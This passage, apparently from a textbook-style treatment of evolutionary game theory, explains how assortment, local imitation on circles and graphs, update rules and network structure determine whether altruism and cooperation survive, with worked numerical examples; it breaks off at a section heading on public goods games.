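Alger's result requires partners to read each other's dispositions accurately before they act, which is difficult for strangers who meet only once. The private model instead assumes that people don't know each other's preferences. Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen (2020) point out in *Homo Moralis and regular altruists* that humans are better than other animals at working out what others want, which is hard to reconcile with a theory that explains human morality by ignorance of others' preferences. They add that people behave morally towards unrelated strangers. Alger and Weibull can answer this second objection more easily, since people also tend to interact with those who share their workplace, language or religion.

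In both models, the index is positive only if rare newcomers meet each other often enough. Alger and Weibull show how this could happen without people recognising each other's types. New values often start in one group, for example when a teacher changes what a class of business students learns about ethics. If 40 students in a class of 100 adopt the new values, and graduates form half of their partnerships with classmates, the index is about 0.2, however rare the values are in society as a whole. The example assumes the values last beyond graduation, which Alger and Weibull leave as an empirical question.

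Akdeniz and colleagues also found a counterexample to the stability theorem in *Homo Moralis*. In a game where the index is 1/2, residents with the supposedly stable preferences give 1.5 and earn 3.75. Newcomers who randomise equally between 1.45 and 1.55 earn about 3.751, so they can invade. Akdeniz and colleagues call this a relatively minor failure, and repair the theorem by restricting which newcomers it covers. Alger and Weibull (2016) extended the theory to groups of any finite size, but their proof that other preferences are unstable had a gap. Alger and Weibull (2022), in *Evolution and Kantian morality*, proved the claim under a stronger assumption.

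A more damaging criticism concerns games in which the two players earn more on average by acting differently. Suppose each player receives four times the larger contribution, and giving g lowers the giver's payoff by g². Two fully moral players each choose what would be best if both chose it, so each gives 2 and earns 4. Two altruists with w = 1 can instead settle on one giving 4 and the other nothing. The giver then earns 0 and the other earns 16, an average of 8. Akdeniz and colleagues show that once players can coordinate on such unequal arrangements, *homo moralis* with κ = a can become unstable, while ordinary altruists with w = a do not. Something similar happens when players can randomise.

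Alger and Weibull had partly anticipated this criticism. If a public signal assigns each player a role, "do what would be best if everyone did it" can mean "give 4 in the first role and nothing in the second", and moral players then reach the better outcome too. Without such a signal, the criticism holds. It doesn't apply to the earlier public good with diminishing returns, where moral players and altruists give the same amounts. For that kind of good, whether people are moral or altruistic matters less than whether their partners can tell.

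Both models also take the index of assortativity as given. *The preferences of Homo Moralis are unstable under evolving assortativity* (Newton, 2014) shows that the private-preference result fails if assortativity itself evolves.

Real partners probably know each other's dispositions only partly. Alger and Weibull list partial knowledge as a possible extension of their model with known preferences. In the two-player public good, it would probably lead to a partial cutback, with stable altruism between the values in the table's two columns.

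## Altruists in clusters: imitation on a circle

The assortment that Alger and Weibull take as given can arise when players stay in one place and copy their neighbours. *Altruists, Egoists and Hooligans in a Local Interaction Model* (Eshel, Samuelson and Shaked, 1996) shows how this happens on a circle, where each player interacts only with the two players next to them.

Every player is either an altruist (a contributor) or an egoist (a free-rider). An altruist gives 1 to each neighbour at a net cost of C to itself. A player therefore earns 1 for each altruist next to it, minus C if it is an altruist itself. This is equivalent to playing a donation game with each neighbour, with benefit b = 1 and cost c = C/2.

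At the end of each period, all players revise their type at the same time. Each player compares the two types' average payoffs among itself and its two neighbours, and adopts the type with the higher average. A player whose neighbours both share its type doesn't change.

### The border between altruists and egoists

Suppose a long run of altruists meets a long run of egoists.

| Player | Altruist neighbours | Payoff | Payoff if C = 0.4 |
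|---|---|---|---|
| Second altruist from the border | 2 | 2 − C | 1.6 |
| Altruist at the border | 1 | 1 − C | 0.6 |
| Egoist at the border | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second egoist from the border | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With C = 0.4, the egoist at the border sees one altruist, who earned 0.6, and two egoists (itself and the next one along), who earned 0.5 on average, so it becomes an altruist. The altruist at the border sees two altruists, who earned 1.1 on average, and one egoist, who earned 1, so it stays an altruist. The border therefore moves one place toward the egoists every period.

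In general, the egoist converts if 1 − C > 1/2, and the altruist stays if 3/2 − C > 1. Both conditions simplify to C < 1/2. If C > 1/2, both inequalities reverse and the clusters of altruists shrink.

The egoist that converts was earning more than the altruist it copied. It switches because the egoist on its other side earned so little. Its payoff first drops from 1 to 0.6, but a period later the next egoist also converts, and the first convert's payoff rises to 1.6.

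An altruist creates benefits worth 2, so the population as a whole gains from altruism whenever the cost C is below 2. The condition for altruists to advance is fairly strict, because those benefits must be more than four times the cost.

### Small groups

A lone altruist earns −C next to egoists who earn 1, so it becomes an egoist in the next period. Two adjacent altruists each earn 0.6 (again with C = 0.4), see an egoist earning 1 and become egoists. Meanwhile, the egoists on either side of the pair become altruists, for the same reason as at a long border. That leaves two lone altruists with two egoists between them, and both become egoists a period later. Three adjacent altruists can survive, because the middle one earns 1.6 and the players at the ends see this. If egoists surround them, the run grows to five, then seven, and so on.

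A lone egoist among altruists earns 2, the highest payoff possible on the circle, and both its neighbours copy it. The middle egoist of the three now has no altruist neighbour and earns 0, while the outer two earn 1. Each outer egoist compares the 0.5 that it and the middle egoist earn on average with the 0.6 that its altruist neighbour earns, and switches back to altruism. The middle egoist is then alone again, and the cycle repeats. Eshel and colleagues call this pattern a blinker.

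A pair of egoists stays as it is. Each has one altruist neighbour and earns 1, and neither has an egoist neighbour who earns less. The altruists beside them remain altruists because 1.1 is more than 1. Any longer run of egoists between established runs of altruists shrinks by one player at each end per period until it becomes a pair or a blinker.

Blinkers exist only because all players revise at the same time. If each player instead revises with some fixed probability each period, eventually only one neighbour of a lone egoist copies it, forming a stable pair of egoists. Eshel and colleagues show that their other results still hold under this change.

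### Where the population comes to rest

The population can settle into all egoists, all altruists, or a mixture. In a mixture, runs of at least three altruists are separated by either a pair of egoists or a blinker. Since a blinker contains two egoists on average, altruists make up at least 60% of any mixture. The minimum occurs when runs of three altruists alternate with pairs of egoists all the way round the circle.

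At that minimum, two-thirds of an altruist's neighbours are altruists, compared with half of an egoist's, so the assortativity index is only 1/6. By the rule ab > c, altruists earn more than egoists on average only if C is below 1/3. With C = 0.4, altruists earn 0.93 on average and egoists earn 1. Yet nobody switches, because the altruists at both ends of each run see the middle altruist, who earns 1.6, and not the average for all altruists. When players compare themselves only with their neighbours, the index alone does not determine whether altruists survive.

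Altruists don't need to be common at the start. A run of five altruists always survives, and so does a run of three or four with enough egoists on one side. If players start as altruists or egoists at random, the probability of at least one such run approaches 1 as the circle grows. On a circle of 5,000 where one player in ten starts as an altruist, it is about 99%. In a well-mixed population, altruists would die out.

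### Rare mutations

Eshel and colleagues also let each player change type at random, with a small probability μ, after imitating. These mutations represent mistakes, experiments and the occasional player who realizes that egoism brings a higher payoff. They seem bad for altruists, because a lone egoist does well among altruists but a lone altruist among egoists disappears.

Mutations let the population get from any state to any other, so the share of time it spends in each state approaches a long-run distribution that does not depend on where it started. By the theorem, if 0 < C < 1/2 and the number of players N is large enough, the limit of this distribution as μ goes to zero gives positive probability only to resting states and blinker cycles in which at least 60% of players are altruists.

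The proof works by counting mutations. When μ is very small, the population spends almost all its time at rest or in a blinker cycle, and only mutations can move it to a different pattern. A move that needs k mutations at once has probability of order μ^k. As μ shrinks, moves that need fewer mutations therefore become increasingly frequent relative to moves that need more.

Leaving the all-egoist state takes three mutations, which create three adjacent altruists. Returning to it takes at least N/10 mutations in a population of N players, even from the arrangement most favourable to egoists. A mutant egoist in the middle of a run of altruists becomes three egoists in the next period, and blinkers at the two ends of the run can each convert one more altruist. One mutation can therefore break a run of nine altruists into two pairs, which then die out, but it cannot destroy a run of ten.

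These mutations cannot accumulate over time. If a mutant egoist appears next to an existing patch of egoists, it joins the patch, which then shrinks back. The mutations therefore have to hit every run of altruists at nearly the same time.

Suppose N is 100 and μ is 1 in 1,000. In an all-egoist population, three adjacent players mutate together about once in 10 million periods. Ten or more mutations in the same period happen about once in 60 quadrillion periods, and most of those would be in the wrong places to eliminate the altruists.

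The first of these figures is also a reason for caution, since altruism could take far longer to arise in a small group of egoists than any real group lasts. It arises sooner in larger populations because the circle has more places where the three mutants can appear. Eshel and colleagues point out that their theorem also holds if μ stays fixed and N grows, and they distrust results of this kind that depend on which limit one takes first.

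### When a higher cost helps altruists

Now suppose that an altruist gives 1 to each of its four nearest neighbours, and each player compares itself with the same four. Eshel and colleagues found, to their surprise, that a higher cost of altruism can then leave more altruists.

| | C between 3/4 and 5/6 | C between 5/6 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum share of altruists in a mixture | 1/2 | 5/9 |
| Shortest run of altruists in a mixture | 3 | 5 |
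| Long-run outcome as mutations become rare | Only egoists | Always some altruists |

The figure of 5/6 comes from runs of three altruists. Suppose such a run has a long stretch of egoists on one side and, on the other, a single egoist followed by more altruists. The altruist next to the long stretch sees three altruists, whose average payoff is 7/3 − C, and two egoists, whose average payoff is 3/2. It remains an altruist if C is below 5/6. At a higher cost it becomes an egoist, so only longer runs last.

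Lower costs let altruists survive in shorter runs with more egoists between them, but this arrangement makes the whole population fragile. Eshel and colleagues give an example with 16 players in which a single mutation in the last position eliminates altruism.

| Period | Players (A = altruist, E = egoist) | Altruists |
|---|---|---|
| Before the mutation | `AEEEEEAAAEAAAAAA` | 10 |
| Mutation | `AEEEEEAAAEAAAAAE` | 9 |
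| 1 | `EEEEAAAEEEEEAEEE` | 4 |
| 2 | `EEAAEEEAAEEEEEEE` | 4 |
| 3 | `EEEEEEEEEEEEEEEE` | 0 |

At the lower cost, the population can go from all altruists to all egoists through a series of single mutations, settling after each one. Returning to all altruists takes four simultaneous mutations. Mutation counting therefore selects the all-egoist state.

This result is much less secure than the one for immediate neighbours because the single mutations have to occur in particular places and in a particular order, which becomes very unlikely on a large circle. If N grows while μ stays fixed, the conclusion reverses, and Eshel and colleagues leave open which limit is the better approximation. Raising the cost C to between 1 and 5/4 increases the minimum share of altruists to 60%, but above 5/4 only egoists survive.

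### Hooligans

Eshel and colleagues use the word *hooligans* for players who gain by harming their neighbours. The word covers both people who litter or pollute to save money or effort and people who enjoy doing damage.

To include them, suppose that each player of type 1 adds K₁ to each neighbour's payoff at a cost of C₁, and each player of type 2 adds K₂ at a cost of C₂, where K₁ is greater than K₂. Either effect can be negative, and so can either cost. Eshel and colleagues prove that imitation then depends only on the ratio

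(C₁ − C₂)/(K₁ − K₂).

The smaller effect, K₂, reaches every player from both sides, so it cancels out of any comparison between them. Only the ratio of the remaining differences matters, and for altruists and egoists that ratio is C.

Suppose disposing of rubbish properly costs a player 0.4, and littering lowers the payoff of each of the player's two neighbours by 1. The ratio of cost to harm per neighbour is 0.4, so in the long run at least 60% of players dispose of their rubbish properly. If disposal costs 0.6, nearly everyone litters, even though each act of littering lowers the neighbours' combined payoff by 2.

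The same result applies if both types do harm. When the ratio is below 1/2, players who do less damage survive against players who do more. The type that imitation favours therefore need not be altruistic.

### Players who do not imitate the average

The model's results depend heavily on how players make decisions. A player who chooses the best reply to its neighbours' behaviour always becomes an egoist, because egoism saves C whatever the neighbours do. If everyone chose this way, altruism would disappear after one period.

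Eshel and colleagues defend imitation by arguing that people often do not know what game they are in or what their options would bring, but can usually tell who is doing well. This assumption is plausible for income or prestige, but it also means that altruism in the model depends on players seeing their neighbours' payoffs but not noticing that they could save C.

Some populations may contain both imitators and players who choose a best reply. *Altruistic Versus Rational Behavior in a Public Good Game* found that letting players choose between the two rules does not affect the outcome if nobody makes mistakes, but changes long-run outcomes if mistakes are possible. Matros (2012), in *Altruistic Versus Egoistic Behavior in a Public Good Game*, concluded that altruism might survive if players switch rules less often than they err in choosing a strategy and neighbourhoods are neither too small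 nor too large.

The outcome also depends on imitators comparing average payoffs. If each player instead copies whoever earned most among itself and its two neighbours, an egoist at a border, with a payoff of 1, no longer copies an altruist who earned 0.6. The altruist at the border still follows the inner altruist, who earned 1.6, so the border stops moving. Three adjacent altruists can then survive among egoists but cannot spread. Single mutations can also shrink any run of altruists one player at a time. Leaving the all-egoist state still takes three mutations, but the population can reach it from any other resting state one mutation at a time, so mutation counting now favours the egoists.

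### A good that reaches further than imitation

In the original model, the players who benefit from an altruist are also those who might copy it. *Altruism and Local Interaction* (Hedlund, 2012) studies a circle on which an altruist also benefits players too far away to copy it.

Suppose an altruist gives 1 to each of the m nearest players on either side, but players still compare themselves only with their immediate neighbours. At a border between long runs, the last altruist and the first egoist both receive m. The next altruist receives m + 1 and the next egoist receives m − 1. These differences are the same as before, so altruists still advance if C is below 1/2.

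However, a run of altruists is harder to start. It needs at least m + 2 members, because in a shorter run the inner altruists receive no more than those at the ends. A patch of egoists can also grow larger, to about m + 1 players. If the good reaches ten players on either side, altruism can spread among egoists only after 12 adjacent mutants appear, compared with three in the original model.

Hedlund's results fit this arithmetic. If players do not experiment (the equivalent of mutation), altruism can prevail and coexist with egoism as long as the good does not reach everyone. If they do experiment, altruism lasts only in populations that are large relative to the number of players each altruist benefits.

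Population size also matters in *Imitation of Cooperation in Prisoner's Dilemma Games with Some Local Interaction* (Janssen 2000), where payoffs come partly from neighbours and partly from interaction with the whole population. For a large class of parameters, cooperation emerges in large populations and defection prevails in small ones. Janssen notes that this differs from the conventional view that larger populations cooperate less.

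### Partial cooperation

People can also help some neighbours and not others. *Naïve Imitation and Partial Cooperation in a Local Public Goods Model* (Herings, Peeters and colleagues, 2019) added a partial cooperator, who gives 1 to only one neighbour, chosen by a coin flip. Each gift costs c, so a partial cooperator pays c and an altruist pays 2c. The cost c is below 1/4, which matches C < 1/2 in the original model.

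A partial cooperator who receives something from both sides earns 2 − c, while the most an altruist can earn is 2 − 2c. Altruists' giving helps neighbouring partial cooperators reach this higher payoff and attract imitators. Herings and colleagues found that partial cooperation limits the spread of altruism, and that relatively large initial groups of altruists can help partial cooperators spread. Once the population has settled, partial cooperators never coexist with either of the other types. If they take over, players give half as much as a population of altruists would.

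Chance can greatly affect how giving changes from one period to the next. Herings, Peeters and Tenev, in *Directed reciprocity subverts cooperation in highly adaptive populations* (2024), give an example with six players in a circle: two altruists, two partial cooperators and two egoists, in that order. They make six gifts in total. In the next period, they make eight if both partial cooperators happened to give towards the altruists, but only two if both gave towards the egoists.

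The 2024 study also let partial cooperators favour a neighbour who had just given them something. In more than 12 million simulations on a circle of 60 players, this reciprocity increased giving when players usually kept their old strategy even after seeing a better one, and it left fewer egoists and more altruists. When players adapted quickly, reciprocity reduced giving. Partial cooperators then gained at the expense of altruists, and there were no fewer egoists.

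In all these models, the shape of the circle helps altruists persist, because only the two at the ends of a run have an egoist next to them, however long the run is. On a grid, a group of altruists can be so irregular in shape that nearly all its members have egoist neighbors. Eshel and colleagues could not prove comparable results for grids. They pointed instead to simulations by Martin Nowak and Robert May, in which a significant share of altruists persisted from many starting arrangements, although these simulations did not include mutations.

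## The benefit a graph requires, and why the update rule matters

In the simulations Nowak and May published in 1992, each player on a square grid played a prisoner's dilemma with its immediate neighbours. Every player then updated at the same time, copying the highest earner among itself and those neighbours. Cooperators survived in compact clusters, where they gained more from one another than they lost to defectors at the edges. Nowak calls this "spatial reciprocity" in his textbook *Evolutionary Dynamics*.

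Suppose each player has eight neighbours and plays the donation game with all of them. Along a straight border, a cooperator has five cooperating neighbours and earns 5b − 8c, while a defector has three and earns 3b. The defector switches if the cooperator earned more, which requires b to exceed 4c. The online tutorial EvoLudo gives a rough limit for cluster survival under this kind of rule, which also works out to b = 4c in the donation game. Cooperators at corners and ragged edges are more vulnerable because they have fewer cooperating neighbours.

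Chance plays no part in these simulations, so the outcome depends only on the payoffs and the starting arrangement. Symmetrical starting arrangements can produce kaleidoscope-like patterns that never settle into anything a simple rule could describe. EvoLudo reports that adding noise tends to shrink the range of payoffs in which cooperators survive. Later studies of graphs included chance in the updating and examined how likely cooperation was to take over.

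### Fixation probability and weak selection

A finite population on a connected graph eventually ends up with a single strategy if players change strategy one at a time at random, nobody mutates, and even a less successful neighbour has some chance of spreading its strategy. The fixation probability of cooperation is the probability that one cooperator, placed at random among N − 1 defectors, leads to a population made up entirely of cooperators. This probability would be 1/N if payoffs made no difference, so selection favours cooperation if it is above 1/N.

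Most exact results also assume weak selection, meaning that the game has only a small effect on a player's success. Fitness is then 1 + δ × payoff, with δ close to zero. Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, justify this on the grounds that a game is usually only one of many influences on fitness. Weak selection also makes the mathematics manageable, because one can work out how strategies would cluster if payoffs had no effect, and then add the small effect of payoffs.

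### Three update rules on a circle

The result depends on how players replace or copy one another. Three rules are common:

- **Death-birth.** A random player dies. Its neighbours compete for the empty place, each with a chance proportional to its fitness, and the winner's offspring inherits the winner's strategy. Nowak and colleagues also interpret this as learning: a random player decides to revise and copies one of its neighbours, with better-paid neighbours more likely to be copied.
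- **Birth-death.** The whole population competes to reproduce, each player with a chance proportional to its fitness. The winner's offspring then replaces a random neighbour.
- **Pairwise comparison.** A random player compares payoffs with one random neighbour. In the version that Hauert and Miȩkisz (2018), in *Effects of sampling interaction partners and competitors in evolutionary games*, use, the player copies the neighbour with probability 1/2 if they earned the same, and with a higher probability if the neighbour earned more.

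Birth-death and death-birth updating give practically the same result in a large well-mixed population, but different results on a circle. Suppose a long run of cooperators meets a long run of defectors. The cooperator at the border earns b − 2c and the one behind it earns 2b − 2c. The defector at the border earns b and the one behind it earns nothing.

Under death-birth updating, the border moves only when one of the two players beside it dies. If the defector dies, the cooperator at the border, with payoff b − 2c, competes for the empty site with the second defector, whose payoff is 0. If the cooperator dies, the second cooperator, with payoff 2b − 2c, competes with the defector at the border, whose payoff is b. In both cases the cooperator is more likely to fill the site if b > 2c.

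Under birth-death updating and pairwise comparison, only the two players at the border matter. The cooperator earns b − 2c and the defector earns b, so the defector always earns 2c more. The border therefore tends to move towards the cooperators, however large b is.

Ohtsuki and colleagues also studied an imitation rule, in which a player keeps its strategy or copies a neighbour's, with chances proportional to its own fitness and each neighbour's. On the circle, cooperators need b > 4c under this rule, so counting one's own payoff doubles the benefit that cooperation requires. This condition matches the one Eshel and colleagues found for their imitators (C < 1/2, with b = 1 and c = C/2), because both comparisons involve the same payoffs.

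### Why the benefit must exceed the number of neighbours

For a large regular graph with k neighbours per player, Ohtsuki and colleagues found that weak selection under death-birth updating favours cooperation if

b/c > k.

The circle is the case k = 2. On other graphs, clusters can break up into complicated shapes, so the analysis uses an approximation that tracks only how often neighbouring players have the same strategy.

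Suppose a player dies, and a cooperator and a defector among its neighbours compete for its place. Both received the same amount from the dead player, so any difference in what they received comes from their k − 1 other neighbours. On average, the cooperator has one more cooperator among these than the defector has, so it receives b more. But it has also paid c for each of its k neighbours, so its average payoff is higher if b > ck.

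The extra cooperator comes from the way strategies spread. When a cooperator's offspring replaces a dead defector, it gains links to its parent and to any cooperators among the defector's other k − 1 neighbours. When a defector's offspring replaces a dead cooperator, the population loses the dead cooperator's links to any cooperators among its other k − 1 neighbours. Under weak selection, these two kinds of replacement are almost equally common, so the number of links between cooperators can hold steady only if a cooperator has, on average, one more cooperator among k − 1 neighbours than a defector has.

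This makes the assortativity index 1/(k − 1), the value that Iyer and Killingback inferred from earlier network results. By the rule ab > c, cooperators would then need only b/c > k − 1. With four neighbours and b = 3.5c, cooperators earn more than defectors on average across the population, yet death-birth updating does not favour them. On average, a cooperator has 4/3 more cooperating neighbours than a defector, but when the two compete for the same place they share a neighbour, and the difference is only one. Evolution on a graph depends on how players' payoffs compare with those of their rivals, so a strategy can earn more on average across the population and still not be favoured.

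### Small populations

The rule b/c > k assumes that the population is much larger than the neighbourhood. Ohtsuki and colleagues ran a million simulations for each setting, with 100 or 500 players, and found that b/c > k was necessary but not quite sufficient. The fit was better with 500 players. Allen, Lippner and colleagues (2016), in *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure*, give the exact condition for a regular graph under weak selection:

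b/c > (N − 2)/(N/k − 2), provided that k is less than N/2.

With 100 players and four neighbours each, the threshold is 98/23, or about 4.26.

| Neighbours per player | Required b/c, N = 100 | Required b/c, N = 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.04 | 2.01 |
| 4 | 4.26 | 4.05 |
| 8 | 9.33 | 8.23 |
| 20 | 32.67 | 21.65 |
| 50 | No benefit is enough | 62.25 |

If everyone neighbours everyone else, k is N − 1 and the formula gives 1 − N, the negative ratio that Wang and colleagues calculated for a well-mixed population. When the threshold is negative, selection can favour spite instead of altruism, if the harm to neighbours is large enough relative to its cost.

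Cooperation can be "favoured" even when nearly all lone cooperators disappear. Suppose there are 100 players with four neighbours each, fitness depends on the average payoff per neighbour, b = 5, c = 1 and δ = 0.01. A lone cooperator's chance of taking over is then about 1.085%, compared with 1% if payoffs did not matter. A lone defector's chance is about 0.915%.

### When the recipients of help are also rivals

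Birth-death updating produces just as much clustering under weak selection, but cooperators get no advantage from it. When a cooperator and a defector are neighbours, the cooperator has on average one more cooperator among its other k − 1 neighbours than the defector has, but the defector has this cooperator as a neighbour. The two therefore receive the same help on average, and the cooperator's payoff is lower by ck. *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs* (Chen, McAvoy and Nowak, 2016) shows that birth-death updating never favours cooperation on a regular graph, whatever the starting arrangement of cooperators and defectors.

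Biologists had already found this cancellation in populations whose members stay near their birthplace, which Hamilton called viscous. Help in such populations tends to reach relatives, but relatives also compete for the same local resources. If help lets one relative raise more offspring, those offspring may displace other relatives nearby. Taylor (1992) observes in *Altruism in viscous populations* that the two effects seemed to balance exactly in a 1992 simulation by Wilson, Pollock and Dugatkin, preventing local altruism from evolving.

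The cancellation is consistent with Hamilton's rule. *Genetic relatedness in viscous populations* (1994) argues that the rule still holds if relatedness is measured against local competitors. By this measure, relatedness (R) is zero when a recipient is no more closely related to the helper than the recipient's competitors are, so Rb > c fails for any positive cost.

Hauert and Miȩkisz isolate the effect of helping a rival by adding it to a well-mixed population, where each player earns its average payoff from k partners. If all the partners are random, a cooperator earns c less than a defector. If two competitors always interact with each other as well as with k − 1 random partners, the cooperator gives b to its competitor and gets nothing back, so it earns c + b/k less. Assortment on a graph raises a cooperator's payoff by b/k, the same amount as the extra loss from helping a rival. The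 table combines the two effects for k = 4, b = 6 and c = 1.

| Cooperator's payoff minus its rival's | Rivals interact | Rivals do not interact |
|---|---|---|
| Random partners | −c − b/k = −2.5 | −c = −1 |
| Assortment on a graph | −c = −1 (birth-death) | b/k − c = 0.5 (death-birth) |

Cooperators are ahead only in the last case, where they benefit from assortment without helping the players they compete against.

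Cooperation can be favoured whether birth or death comes first. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* (Allen, Lippner and Nowak, 2019) compared the two standard update rules with two in which payoffs affect who dies. In the first, a random player reproduces and its offspring replaces a neighbour, with low-earning neighbours most at risk. The condition for cooperation is the same as under standard death-birth updating, because the players competing to survive are neighbours of the parent and need not be neighbours of each other. Cooperation is never favoured under the second rule, in which low earners anywhere in the population are more likely to die and a random neighbour's offspring fills the gap.

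Hauert and Miȩkisz conclude that cooperators do better when a player's partners and competitors overlap less. This principle is reliable for comparing update rules, but less so for comparing graphs. On a grid where each player has eight neighbours, many rivals for an empty place are neighbours of each other. Yet under death-birth updating the exact threshold depends only on N and k, so it is the same as on a graph with the same N and k where such rivals never interact. The tighter neighbourhoods must therefore create enough extra assortment to offset the help that goes to rivals.

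If players learn by imitation, the cancellation can be explained by the help a defector has already received from a cooperating neighbour. When the defector compares their payoffs, that help makes defecting look better. Under death-birth updating, the learner ignores its own payoff, which removes the problem. This seems an odd way for people to learn, so the rule b/c > k may overstate how easily cooperation spreads through human imitation.

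Zukewich, Kurella and colleagues (2013), in *Consolidating Birth-Death and Death-Birth Processes in Structured Populations*, defend death-birth updating on other grounds. Natural populations do not alternate strictly between one birth and one death, so their model uses the death-birth rule with probability q at each step and the birth-death rule otherwise. In a large population, cooperators need b/c > k/q. With four neighbours, the required ratio is 8 if half the steps are death-birth. A large enough benefit favours cooperation whenever q is above zero, so Zukewich and colleagues regard pure birth-death updating as an exceptional case whose results may not be robust. But if only one step in ten is death-birth, the required ratio rises to 40, so in practice cooperators may do little better than under pure birth-death updating.

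The right well-mixed baseline for a graph also depends on whether competitors interact with each other. In the snowdrift game, cooperators and defectors coexist even under random mixing. If the cost of clearing the road is half the benefit of getting home, two-thirds of a well-mixed population cooperates. If competitors always interact and each player has four partners, the share drops to four-ninths. Some simulations on grids had found less cooperation than in the standard well-mixed model, which suggested that spatial structure could harm cooperation in this game. Hauert and Miȩkisz find consistently more cooperation on their grids than in a well-mixed population where competitors interact.

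### A condition for any graph

On most networks, some players have more neighbours than others. Allen and colleagues found an exact condition for any connected graph under weak selection and death-birth updating, including graphs where some links are stronger than others.

If payoffs hardly matter, each player got its strategy from a random neighbour, who got it from a random neighbour of its own, and so on back in time. The histories of two players' strategies are therefore two random walks on the graph. When the walks meet, the players have a common ancestor and so share a strategy. The longer two walks take to meet on average, the more time the two players spend with different strategies.

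Let tₙ be the expected meeting time for two players at opposite ends of a random walk of n steps, whose starting point is chosen in proportion to its number of links (or their total strength). Cooperation is favoured if t₃ is greater than t₁ and

b/c > t₂/(t₃ − t₁).

A cooperator's rivals for an empty place are two steps away, and t₂ measures how often the cooperator gives up c when a rival does not. The cooperator's neighbours are one step away from it and a rival's neighbours are three steps away from it, so t₃ − t₁ measures how much more help the cooperator receives than its rival.

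Four players in a line are enough to show the calculation. At each step, one of the two walkers, chosen at random, moves to a random neighbour. If one walker is at an end and the other is next to it, they meet on the next step with probability 3/4. Otherwise, they end up two places apart. Their expected meeting time is therefore 1 plus a quarter of the expected time from two places apart. Solving this equation together with similar ones for the other positions gives these times:

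| Positions of the two players | Expected meeting time |
|---|---|
| An end and the player next to it | 15/7 |
| The two middle players | 23/7 |
| Two places apart | 32/7 |
| The two ends | 39/7 |

Averaging the meeting times over random walks of one, two and three steps gives t₁ = 53/21, t₂ = 32/21 and t₃ = 61/21. The two-step average is low because a two-step walk often returns to its starting point, where the meeting time is zero. The threshold is 32/(61 − 53) = 4, so cooperation requires b/c > 4, even though these players have only 1.5 neighbours on average.

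With three players in a line, no benefit is large enough to favour cooperation. A walk with an odd number of steps always goes from the middle player to an end or from an end to the middle, so t₃ equals t₁. The same happens on a star of any size, where a central player, the hub, is linked to all the others and they have no other links. But if two large stars are linked hub to hub, cooperation needs only b/c > 5/2. If many large stars are joined by linking every pair of hubs, the threshold falls to 3/2, which is below the average of two neighbours per player.

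These examples show that the average number of neighbours does not reliably predict the threshold. Allen and colleagues calculated thresholds for 1.3 million random graphs with 100 to 150 players. On 29% of them, no benefit was large enough to favour cooperation. On the rest, the threshold was always above the average number of neighbours, but it varied a good deal among graphs with the same average. Even two graphs whose players have exactly the same numbers of neighbours can have different thresholds.

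Strong ties between pairs help cooperators most. Suppose all 100 members of a population interact with one another, but each has one partner whose link has 100 times the weight of any other. Each player then has slightly more than half of its interactions with that partner, and cooperation requires b/c of about 4.1. If all links had equal weight, no benefit would be enough. Networks of wild Grevy's zebras and Asiatic wild asses fit the same pattern. Counting every association equally makes them close to a well-mixed population, while giving more weight to close associations makes cooperation possible.

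Even a large group of highly connected players need not rule out cooperation elsewhere. Allen, Lippner and Nowak consider two islands of equal size with very weak links between them. The players on one island form a circle, with two neighbours each, and those on the other are all linked to one another. As the islands grow, the average number of neighbours increases without limit, but the required b/c approaches 4.

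The meeting-time method also works when individuals interact with one set of neighbours and compare themselves with another. The walk that traces ancestry then follows the comparison graph, and a separate step on the interaction graph leads to the player who provides the help. *Evolutionary dynamics of pairwise and group cooperation in heterogeneous social networks* (2025) extends the method to group games.

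### What weak selection leaves out

Under weak selection, a lone cooperator is nearly as likely as a defector to win its first contests, even though it earns less than everyone around it. Stronger selection makes it more likely to lose them. Suppose players on a circle use death-birth updating, but the neighbour with the higher payoff always takes the empty place. A lone cooperator then disappears however large b is, because the defectors competing with it bear no cost. Three adjacent cooperators survive if b > 2c and spread until only two defectors remain. Those two persist because, if either dies, the other earns more than the cooperator competing for the empty place. A single cooperator therefore never takes over the population, even when b > 2c, the condition under which weak selection favours cooperation in a large population.

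The weak-selection formula can still be accurate when payoffs noticeably affect fitness. In simulations with 100 players on four kinds of network, Allen and colleagues found that the formula predicted the threshold well when cooperating reduced fitness by 2.5%, roughly the reduction other researchers had measured for a cooperative behaviour in yeast. There is no comparable formula for stronger selection. The general problem is PSPACE-complete, so no efficient method for solving it is known.

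This limitation matters for the laboratory tests that Ohtsuki and colleagues proposed, because people who earn money from their choices may respond strongly to differences in payoff. It also makes the simulations by Nowak and May hard to compare with b/c > k. In those simulations, even the smallest difference in payoff determined whom a player copied. On a grid where each player had eight neighbours, cooperators advanced across a straight border if b exceeded 4c, whereas under weak selection with death-birth updating, cooperation is favoured in a large population only if b exceeds 8c. Strong selection can therefore make it harder for cooperation to start and easier for an existing cluster to grow.

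## Public goods games with overlapping groups on networks

The rule b/c > k applies to donation games between neighbours. In a public goods game on a graph, contributors also benefit players they are not directly linked to. Perc, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues (2013) describe the standard construction in *Evolutionary dynamics of group interactions on structured populations*. Each player organises one game with all its neighbours and joins the games they organise, so a player with k neighbours plays k + 1 games. On a regular graph, every game has G = k + 1 members. A contributor usually puts c into each game it plays.

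### One contributor's payoff

Suppose eight players form a circle, and four adjacent players contribute while the other four do not. Each player joins three three-player games. Contributors put 1 unit into each of their games and r is 2.4, so each unit gives every member of the group 0.8.

The contributor at one end of the run plays in three games. In its own game, it and one neighbour contribute, so it receives 1.6. In the game that this neighbour organises, all three members contribute and it receives 2.4. In the game that the free-rider on its other side organises, it is the only contributor and receives 0.8. It receives 4.8 in total and contributes 3, so its net payoff is 1.8.

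| Player | Received | Paid | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner contributor | 6.4 | 3 | 3.4 |
| Contributor at the border | 4.8 | 3 | 1.8 |
| Free-rider at the border | 2.4 | 0 | 2.4 |
| Inner free-rider | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

The inner free-rider has no contributing neighbour, so it would get nothing in a donation game. Here it gets 0.8, because the free-rider between it and the border contributor organises a game that includes them both.

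A contributor's three payments return 2.4 to the contributor and give each neighbour 1.6 and each second neighbour 0.8. One could break this down into donation games, but only by adding weaker links between second neighbours. Players copy or replace only their immediate neighbours, whereas the rule b/c > k assumes that payoffs and copying follow the same links, so the rule doesn't apply here.

### The critical multiplication factor

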